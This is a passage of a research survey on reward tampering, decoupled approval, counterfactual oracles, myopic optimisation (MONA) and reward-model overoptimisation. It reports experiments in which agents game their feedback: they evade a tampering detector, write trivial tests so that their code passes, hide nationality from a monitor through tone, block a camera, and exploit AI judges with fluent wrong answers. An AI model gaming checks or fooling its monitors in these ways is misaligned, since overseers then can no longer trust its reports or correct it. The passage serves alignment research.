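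An agent trained against the detector on feedback from the blocks found a way around it. Standard agents moved a single block to where it gave a high score, but this agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector. The earlier check was misleading because it used an agent that the detector had never penalized, so the agent had never learned to avoid it.

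Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with decoupling. Penalizing the tampering that the detector recognizes would discourage it, and decoupling would at least avoid rewarding the tampering it misses. Designers could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system.

### What the overseer has to get right

Decoupled approval requires less of the overseer than a detector does. Rohin Shah makes this point in the Alignment Newsletter with the example of an assistant that could rewrite the file containing its user's ratings. If the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the user only has to notice that this wouldn't help with anything he wants done, even if he doesn't realize it would be tampering.

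In other ways, decoupled approval is harder for Hugh. He has to rate actions that never happen, so he must imagine what they would have led to. He also knows about them only from the query. Decoupling prevents an action from influencing its own rating, but a slanted description of the action still can.

Hugh should also consider what the assistant is likely to do afterwards. The simulated approver rated each action as if the agent would behave perfectly from then on. If Hugh did the same, he might rate starting a difficult repair highly even if the assistant would probably bungle the rest. Better ratings would reflect the agent's current abilities, but they would have to change as it improved, and Uesato and colleagues think people might find this unnatural.

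People could not supply as many ratings as the experiments used, which ran for roughly 100 million steps for each approval agent. Far fewer may be enough, because earlier researchers had used human approval to teach agents an Atari bowling game and simple levels of *Minecraft* with less than 15 minutes of feedback.

The experiments also reset the world after every episode, which undid any tampering, but Shah points out that real tampering may be permanent. The agents learned from experience, so they had to try tampering before they could learn not to do it. That is acceptable if each act does little harm, but not if the agent rewrites its own reward program on its first try. Shah is more hopeful about future systems that reason about their actions in advance, because such a system might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

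Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar condition from their theory of delicate parts of the world. In their account of decoupled approval, the delicate part is whatever produces the feedback, and the default action is a second draw from the agent's own policy. They say that such methods are safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that accidental influence on it is unlikely to do harm, and that earlier work had not acknowledged this requirement.

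Uesato and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that never tampered in training might do so later. The proofs treat each state separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to others.

### Predictions that nobody reads

When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their work on an online forum, they described decoupled approval as closely related to counterfactual oracles. An oracle here is an AI system that can only answer questions, but its answers can still influence people. If investors trust its forecasts, for instance, it can make a forecast come true by announcing it.

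Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the incentive to do this by occasionally hiding an answer from everybody, which they call an erasure. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle receives 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it said. Its reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

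where *F* is the quantity it has to predict, *o* is its answer, and *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score *S* could be −(*F* − *o*)², which has its highest expected value when *o* is the mean of *F*. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the answer can't affect *F*. The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

They tested this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 with no one reading the prediction, an oracle scored on the answers people read could predict 10.5 and be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6, which was correct only when nobody read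 it, because reading it raised the profit to 7.8.

In both designs, the score for an output does not depend on that output's effect on people. The oracle is scored against later events, so it needs no overseer with foresight, but it works only for questions that a machine can check afterwards. With decoupled approval, Hugh can rate a letter that nobody has sent. Decoupled approval also provides a rating at every step, while the oracle learns only from the rare erasures.

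The automated grader must be secure, because an oracle that could manipulate it would have a reason to do so. If people respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first may base its answer on what they will do after reading the second's. A commenter on the essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests that this could happen by accident if several groups ran their own oracles and hid answers at different times, since each oracle would learn from a world that the others had influenced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the imagined world where the system makes its plans, which brings the idea closer to a modelled overseer.

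### Later uses of the idea

Later work on language models took up the idea of rating actions separately from their results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls the decoupling algorithms "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback", meaning feedback on each step of the work instead of on the result. It compares a model trained to imitate worked solutions with one trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The models got similar shares of the answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%), but among correct answers, the first model's reasoning contained errors 11.4% of the time and the second's 19.8%. The experiment supports rating the steps, but it did not test whether doing so prevents tampering, because neither model could tamper with its feedback.

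*MONA* (2025) examines how much an overseer's approval should depend on an action's outcome. An overseer who waits for the outcome may reward an exploit because the result looks good, while one who predicts the action's usefulness will approve only if he can see why it would help. With decoupling, Hugh generally has to predict, because an action the assistant did not take has no outcome to observe.

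Self-promoting actions may be a greater problem for language models than for the agents in REALab, which started with no skills. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without stating the goal. Before any training on the task, GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.3 but only 3.4 by the designers' measure in the tomato-watering world, where a bucket makes every plant look watered. Reinforcement learning on smaller models widened such gaps, and neither finer credit for individual actions nor prompts that encouraged exploration solved the problem. These remedies still scored the models on the actions they took, so the results don't show how well decoupling would have worked. But the guarantee that Uesato and colleagues hoped for requires self-promoting actions to be rare from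 the start, and a model that already exploits its reward before training may take them too often for the guarantee to hold.

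## Myopic optimisation with far-sighted approval

In the apple-collecting tests, most of the drop in tampering came from using approval one step at a time, rather than from decoupling. Researchers call this myopic optimization, because training scores each action without regard to later scores. *MONA*, by a team at Google DeepMind, studies it separately. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", because the overseer considers an action's future consequences when judging it.

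### Where the foresight comes from

Suppose the assistant writes a checklist on Monday and repairs the backups on Tuesday, and Hugh then uses the checklist to rate the repair. A thin checklist would let a poor repair pass.

| Checklist | Hugh's rating on Monday | Best rating available on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Thin | 6 | 10 | 16 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner compares 13 with 16 and writes the thin checklist, while a myopic agent compares only Monday's scores, 7 and 6, and writes the thorough one. This works even if Hugh doesn't suspect a trick, as long as he finds the thin checklist less useful. But if he gave the thin checklist 8 because it was quick to read, the myopic agent would write it too.

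In situation *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, the two kinds of agent choose the action *a* with the highest value of these sums:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*) + E[ Σ<sub>*j*=*i*+1</sub><sup>*T*</sup> γ<sup>*j*−*i*</sup> *r*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>, *a*<sub>*j*</sub>) ]
- MONA: *r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*)

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA have the same first term, the immediate reward for the present step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second term is the expected total of later rewards up to the last step *T*, discounted by γ. Those rewards depend on what the agent has done to its evaluator by then. MONA replaces this second term with *r*<sup>A</sup>, the overseer's present estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice, a single rating can cover both terms.

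The DeepMind team trains a myopic agent by cutting each run into one-step episodes, adding the approval to each step's reward and then updating the policy as usual. An ordinary agent and a myopic one can therefore receive identical ratings, but a later rating can reinforce earlier actions only in the ordinary agent.

The team also use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent choosing on Monday has no incentive to control Tuesday's reward, because that reward is not one of its utility nodes. An ordinary learner does have a path from Monday's action through the later state of the world to Tuesday's reward. The MONA agent still has an incentive to control Monday's reward and approval, for example by making Hugh think a bad step is promising.

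### Exploits that need more than one step

The experiments concern multi-step exploits, which require at least two actions. In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The program's reward was mainly the share of Gemini's own tests that it passed.

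After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, on an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The myopic agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, the myopic agents had lower observed rewards but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The rater did not need to recognize the trick, because the reward for the program could not reinforce the choice of tests.

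In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

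0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The myopic agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, an ordinary agent described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers changed the nationality on applications but kept the correct decisions the same, the ordinary agents' rewards fell sharply and the myopic agents' did not.

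The monitor probably did not cause this concealment. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. The team suspects the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The researchers calculated approval from a policy that did the task as intended, so they assumed an overseer who already knew what good behaviour looked like. A one-step agent did not learn to block the camera, while agents that optimised over longer spans did.

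The team then started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the myopic agent learned to stop. This is stronger evidence about incentives than the other runs, because the agent had used the exploit constantly and the one-step score no longer reinforced it.

The researchers designed all three environments to contain an exploit, so the results don't show how common such exploits are. A fourth environment gave inconclusive results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to make them take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried ways of coordinating but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under myopic training.

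### Perfect foresight would bring the exploit back

The DeepMind team prove that myopic training need not make an agent weak. If the approval of an action equals the total reward an expert would earn after it, then at each step the agent takes the best action for the expert to continue from, and so earns at least as much as the expert does. If the approval equals what the best possible policy would earn after the action, the agent's policy is also the best possible.

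But these proofs concern the observed reward. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera earns the most observed reward, so an overseer who predicted that reward perfectly and based approval on it would teach a myopic agent to block the camera. The agent is safe only if its overseer bases approval on how useful an action will be for the intended task, or at least fails to foresee the exploit.

The loan experiment shows how easily an exploit can return. In another version, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Nationality affected the decisions again, even though training was still myopic.

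*MONA* orders the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to Hugh, they are:

| How Hugh decides what to approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| He predicts how he would finish the task after this step | He rejects good steps that he couldn't follow up himself |
| He predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | He may misjudge the step |
| He asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may count on an exploit without telling him |
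| He finishes the task in a simulation and rates the result | The agent may nudge him into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any exploit that works in the simulation can earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, because Hugh does not have to be able to do the task himself. However, it has the same limit on competence as approval-directed agents.

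### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval with approval from a trained model. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between the two. The first two rows below come from data that the original team released for neural-network agents. The last row shows Heath's best run with learned approval.

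| Training | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer apparently prevented the exploit, but the agent rarely did anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the exploit back. One classifier had also learned to recognize this exploit, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer who has never thought of it.

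The original team tested poor foresight by adding random noise to the ideal approval. With more noise, the agent had to optimize over a longer span to do the task well, which made the exploit more likely. Without any approval, a one-step agent could not learn the task, though it exploited the camera less than one with very noisy approval.

Designers can let the agent optimize over a span between one step and the whole task. In versions of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely optimize over more steps. But designers won't usually know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

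### Manipulation that pays at once

A myopic agent can still use any manipulation that raises the present score. In the programming environment, the program could recognize each test and return the expected answer, which takes only one step. The designers also decide what counts as one step. If the assistant submitted the checklist and the repair together for a single rating, the thin checklist would raise the rating within that step. The DeepMind team recommend that a step be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm in it.

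The timing of the rating also matters. Carroll and colleagues note that if people judge everything by the preferences they end up with, a system can gain by manipulating them even in a single step.

Chatbots already show the problem. Developers often train them on people's ratings of single answers, an approach Carroll and colleagues consider roughly myopic. *Position* (2026), a paper about optimizing language models for users' well-being, argues that such ratings favour agreement and validation even when they are bad for the user in the long run. GPT-4o's flattery is one example.

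A short horizon can even strengthen the incentive to influence people, because it leaves out later losses in reward. Suppose a misleading headline earns a recommender 9 points today but only 4 tomorrow, because the reader now distrusts the recommender, while an honest headline earns 7 on both days. A recommender optimizing for one day would choose the misleading headline, 9 points to 7, while one optimizing for two days would choose the honest headline, 14 points to 13. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, but they conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes every incentive to influence people.

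Far-sighted approval is meant to account for later harms that myopic optimisation ignores. If Hugh expects a misleading headline to lose readers' trust, he can give it a low rating today. This works for clickbait, which many people recognize, but it does little to protect Hugh himself from manipulation, since he would have to notice it while it was happening.

### When one-step training produces far-sighted behaviour

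Removing an incentive from the training objective does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. *MONA* acknowledges that a model may pursue exploits for reasons that did not come from this training, such as a "character" it acquired earlier. It also cites Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained myopically may learn to optimize for something within a task.

An agent that cares only about its present reward may also conclude that it should help other versions of itself. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent 1 point, while DEFERENCE takes 1 point from it and gives the previous episode's agent 10. If the agent in every episode pressed DEFERENCE, each would lose 1 point and receive 10 from its successor. An agent that expected its successor to choose as it does might therefore press DEFERENCE, even though pressing it directly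 lowers its own score.

Far-sighted behaviour can also arise without such reasoning if the training procedure selects for it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change their own future inputs, as a news recommender does when it changes what its readers like. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner would not learn the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive while the score stays the same.

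Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. It receives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because the agent accepts a lower reward now to improve its own later circumstances. The assistant would do the same if it neglected its work today to put Hugh in a better mood for tomorrow's ratings.

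An ordinary policy-gradient learner that counted only the present reward learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that regularly cooperates earns 0 per step and one that regularly defects earns −1/2, so the non-myopic selection between learners is more likely to copy cooperators, even though each learner's own updates are still myopic.

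A company could create the same pressure by selecting assistants manually. If it trained several assistants myopically, let each work with its own reviewer for a month, and kept the one with the best recent ratings, it would favour an assistant that had spent the month winning over its reviewer.

A Q-learning agent that counted only present rewards also learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, without any population, so selection over a longer period is not the only cause. As in the decoupling experiments, the agent's past and present actions came from the same changing policy, so cooperation tended to coincide with the good conditions that earlier cooperation had created. The agent learned to cooperate only when the researchers gave it a particular starting memory and state; otherwise it learned to defect.

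Krueger and colleagues propose rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner benefits from any investment. For the company, this would mean moving each assistant to a different reviewer every day. Rotation mostly prevented cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although ten learners rotated after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a simulated news service, readers grew more interested in the topics they saw and kept using the service if they liked its articles. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. Rotating recommenders between groups of readers did not noticeably slow the change, because the groups had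 become so different that what a recommender learned from one no longer suited the next.

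## Exploiting the errors of a modelled overseer

Since Hugh can't supply all the ratings an agent needs, designers replace him with a model trained on the ratings he has given. The model will be wrong about some actions, and an agent that searches for the highest-rated action will tend to find one the model overrates.

Let *q*(*a*) be the rating Hugh would give action *a* if he knew everything the agent knows, and let *M*(*a*) be the model's estimate of that rating. The model's error is *e*(*a*) = *M*(*a*) − *q*(*a*). The agent takes the action with the highest *M*(*a*), which equals *q*(*a*) + *e*(*a*). It exploits an error when it chooses an action over one with a higher *q* because the chosen action has a larger *e*.

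For example, Hugh may have given high ratings to long reports because only careful workers wrote them, and the model may have learned to reward length. The assistant can repair the backups, which both Hugh and the model would rate 8, or leave them broken and write a 90-page plan for repairing them, which Hugh would rate 2 and the model would rate 9. It writes the plan, and the backups stay broken. Hugh is at the beach and never sees the plan. This is neither manipulation nor tampering, because nobody has misled or pressured Hugh, and the model and its inputs are intact.

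The difference is smaller when the model is accurate enough to reproduce Hugh's weaknesses. A plan might contain an argument that would persuade the real Hugh to do anything, and the model would predict that he'd rate the plan a 10. The agent would then have found a way to manipulate Hugh without ever trying it on him.

### The best-looking of 100 plans

Suppose a plan's true quality *Q* and the model's error *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score *S* = *Q* + *E* then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the highest of 100 scores is about √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55 on average.

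The formula for how much of this is quality appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). When both means are 0,

E[*Q* | *S* = *s*] = *s* · Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

The two variances are equal here, so the score is half quality and half error. The best-looking plan has an expected quality of about 1.77, while someone who could see quality directly would find one with a quality of 2.51.

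| Plans compared | Expected score of the best-looking plan | Its expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The overestimate grows as the agent searches more plans, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The expected quality of the chosen plan also grows, so the agent's designers end up disappointed but not worse off. A less accurate model makes the search less useful but not harmful. If the error had a variance of 9, the highest-scoring of 100 plans would have a score of about 7.93 and an expected quality of 0.79.

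### When a few errors are enormous

This reassuring result depends on the shape of the error distribution. When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a score of 10 most likely combines a quality near 5 with an error near 5. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a very high score usually comes from an extreme error and ordinary quality.

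A model might rate 999 plans in 1,000 perfectly but, through a fault, add a random bonus of 1,000 to 2,000 points to the remaining one. If an agent searches 100 plans, there is a 90% chance that none of them is overrated, so the top-rated plan has an expected quality of about 2.3. If it searches 10,000, the top-rated plan is almost certainly an overrated one. The agent has then picked the plan for the size of its bonus, so the expected quality falls to about 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

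Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for plans that score above a threshold *t*, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is heavy and the quality's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected quality of these plans approaches the average for all plans as *t* rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality increases without limit.

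They also examine a common safeguard, which is to penalize a policy for departing from the one it started as. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy *P* and the old policy *P*<sub>0</sub>:

KL = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) · log(*P*(*x*) / *P*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)).

Heavy-tailed errors defeat this safeguard because a policy can raise its average score greatly while hardly changing. Suppose the old policy produces an answer whose score has an error above 1,000,000 once in a trillion times. A new policy that does so once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10. The KL divergence between the two policies is only about 0.00015, and the answers are no better on average.

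Real evaluators may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the samples looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. An automated search for text that the larger model would overrate found nothing extreme enough to produce the effect. They caution that later reward models may have heavier tails. They also note that their reassuring theorems assume errors are independent of quality, which is probably not true of real errors.

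### Curves that rise and then fall

The evaluators in these tests came from reward modelling. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach as learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training a separate policy to maximize it. The approach assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing a policy more strongly against a model that has learned those intentions imperfectly.

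Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human and supplied the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimized language models against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system writes *n* answers and submits the one the proxy rates highest, which is a modelled overseer in its simplest form. The other method was reinforcement learning. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

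- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

Independent normal error can't explain the fall, because with such error more search would always help. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Larger proxies and more data improved the results. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more.

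Hugh's labels may not match what he wants, an error the experiment leaves out because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition. Removing the separate reward model doesn't help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same kind of curve to methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true improvement a given amount of feedback can support. If responses have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain is at most

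σ √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *K* is the KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons in the data and *p* is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses and reveal nothing about any others. No policy can expect to do better than the best response it has information about. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling only from 3.77σ to 5.16σ.

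They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(log *M*). For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) fitted about as well as log *M* (R² of 0.992 and 0.990) and far better than growth in proportion to *M* (0.571). Collecting more of Hugh's ratings therefore helps, but each further improvement takes many times more ratings.

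### Judges that accept wrong answers

Developers increasingly use a general language model to judge each answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with a frozen AI judge as the only source of reward. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, over 150 training steps. Both columns use the same 200 problems, which the model had not trained on.

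| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge approved the answer. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points. The smaller model still showed no clear improvement, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The weaker judges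 are more likely to be responsible for its decline when trained with them.

Training compared 64 answers at each step, so the judge rated 9,600 answers in 150 steps. Hugh would need 160 hours to rate that many at a minute each. A person makes errors too, but training can easily probe the same errors in a frozen model thousands of times.

In most training runs, nobody knows in advance what the judge's errors are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They tracked the score without the bonus separately. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. Exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps, and it began sooner when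 the feature had tended to accompany good answers early in training. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without a planted error scored 47.4, and one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

A judge can also look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports on a judge whose developers tuned its instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set. On the full set, agreement was 51.9%. An automated optimizer working against a judge of this kind began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate containing keywords that raised the score.

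### Turner's argument against aiming at the grade

Alex Turner argues that failures like these follow from the design and that better models won't remove them. He objects to any agent whose goal is to find plans that a grader, his word for an evaluator, will rate highly. For this agent, a plan that fools the grader is a success, and the plan that fools it most completely may be the most successful one available, so the agent has a reason to look for inputs that mislead the grader.

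The grader may be a person, a reward model or the answer Hugh would give after a month's thought. It need not exist in the world, so the argument applies to approval-directed agents that do not interfere with the real Hugh. The argument is consistent with Turner's claim that training on reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, because here the designers intend the agent to seek high ratings.

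Turner illustrates the point with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. At first the two behave alike. But the second boy eventually notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates any plan that involves being near the teacher more highly, so the boy spends less time working and more time at the gym. If he became extremely intelligent, he would look for whatever argument or string of symbols would push her rating as high as possible, whereas the first boy would gain nothing by doing so.

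Turner expects a sufficiently clever search to defeat a grader for a simple goal, such as planting flowers, as surely as one for human values. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

He allows that the danger depends on how many options the agent has. An approval-directed agent with only a few buttons to press has little chance of finding a misleading option. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects that some actions will be seriously misleading and that a smart agent will find them.

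### Whether other designs escape it

Paul Christiano had addressed a related worry about a year after his first essay on approval-directed agents. The designers of such an agent have to define the overseer and what he would think on reflection, and any mistake may lead the agent astray. Christiano points out that the designers of a goal-directed agent face exactly the same kind of problem, since they have to define its goal.

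He thinks the approval-directed agent may even have the easier version, because Hugh needs to know only what the agent knows. For instance, if one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh needs to know only which box is more likely to contain it, not which one actually does.

This is a good reply to anyone who prefers a fixed goal and a search through all possible plans, but Turner rejects that design too, for the same reason. He proposes instead an agent like the first boy, which considers a few plans and uses its judgement to choose among them, without treating a high rating as its goal.

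Another reply is Christiano's earlier proposal that the agent also follow Hugh's approval in its internal steps, which would keep it from searching for plans that Hugh would misjudge. Turner argues similarly that an agent of the kind he favours, if it wants diamonds, would not want to spend time on ideas that would fool it about diamonds. In both proposals, the agent makes many small decisions about what to consider instead of running one vast search.

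But they restrain only the searches that the agent decides to run. Wang's models produced many answers during training, which reinforced the ones their judges accepted. Nothing suggests that the models decided to look for the judges' mistakes. An agent with well-approved thoughts could learn to exploit a flawed judge in the same way if its designers trained it against one.

Rohin Shah objects that Turner compares a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values. The mother might just as easily raise a son who values difficult tasks instead of hard work and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. If trainers reward a diamond-making agent for a photograph they mistake for a diamond, the agent may come to want photographs. Shah adds that a grader with errors can still be good enough, as long as the agent can't exploit them.

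Turner answers that errors in an agent's values do less harm than errors in a grader. People love their mothers without having perfect values, but a single badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that wants the highest rating. An agent with values also tries to avoid errors in its own judgement. Shah doubts that this makes much difference. An agent that values diamonds but isn't sure how many impurities a diamond may contain has a reason to make them using as few resources as its concept of a diamond allows, which also pushes it towards objects that the concept wrongly includes.

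The two also disagree about which agents aim at a grade. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program proposes changes to a plan, predicts how many diamonds would result, and keeps the changes that increase the predicted number. Shah thought this looked like an agent optimizing the output of a grader. Turner replied that the program uses its diamond count to accept or reject plans but does not make plans about the count. Demski draws a similar distinction between using an evaluator and mentioning it. Turner conceded that he had no general definition that separated agents that aim at a grade from those that do not.

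The distinction matters for tampering but does not protect against the evaluator's errors. A present-evaluator agent uses its evaluator in this way and still chooses the plan with the highest sum of quality and error. Turner therefore emphasises where the plans come from. An agent trained to get high grades learns to propose plans such as studying the grader, while one trained around diamonds learns to propose plans about diamonds. Shah agrees that training shapes the proposals, but replies that safety would then depend on the training history, which Turner's distinction between the two kinds of agent leaves out.

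Shah seems right about this, so the dispute is partly about measurement. Using a moderately inaccurate model of Hugh to choose among three plans from an assistant that was trying to do the job is unlikely to do much harm, but the same model is unreliable for choosing among all possible three-paragraph messages.

### What the remedies have achieved

Limiting the search has the clearest support. With the evaluator that adds an enormous bonus to one plan in 1,000, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring 1% of plans would choose a faulty one about a tenth of the time, because faulty plans make up a tenth of that group. If the faulty plans are no worse than average, the expected quality is about 2.4, compared with 0 for the top-scoring plan of 10,000. If they are disastrous, choosing one a tenth of the time is still far too often. Turner asks how anyone would choose the cutoff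 and the distribution of plans to draw from.

Marklund and colleagues show theoretically that making a fixed score for outcomes safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Their result concerns scores for outcomes, so it applies more directly to agents that judge whole futures than to agents that choose single actions by approval.

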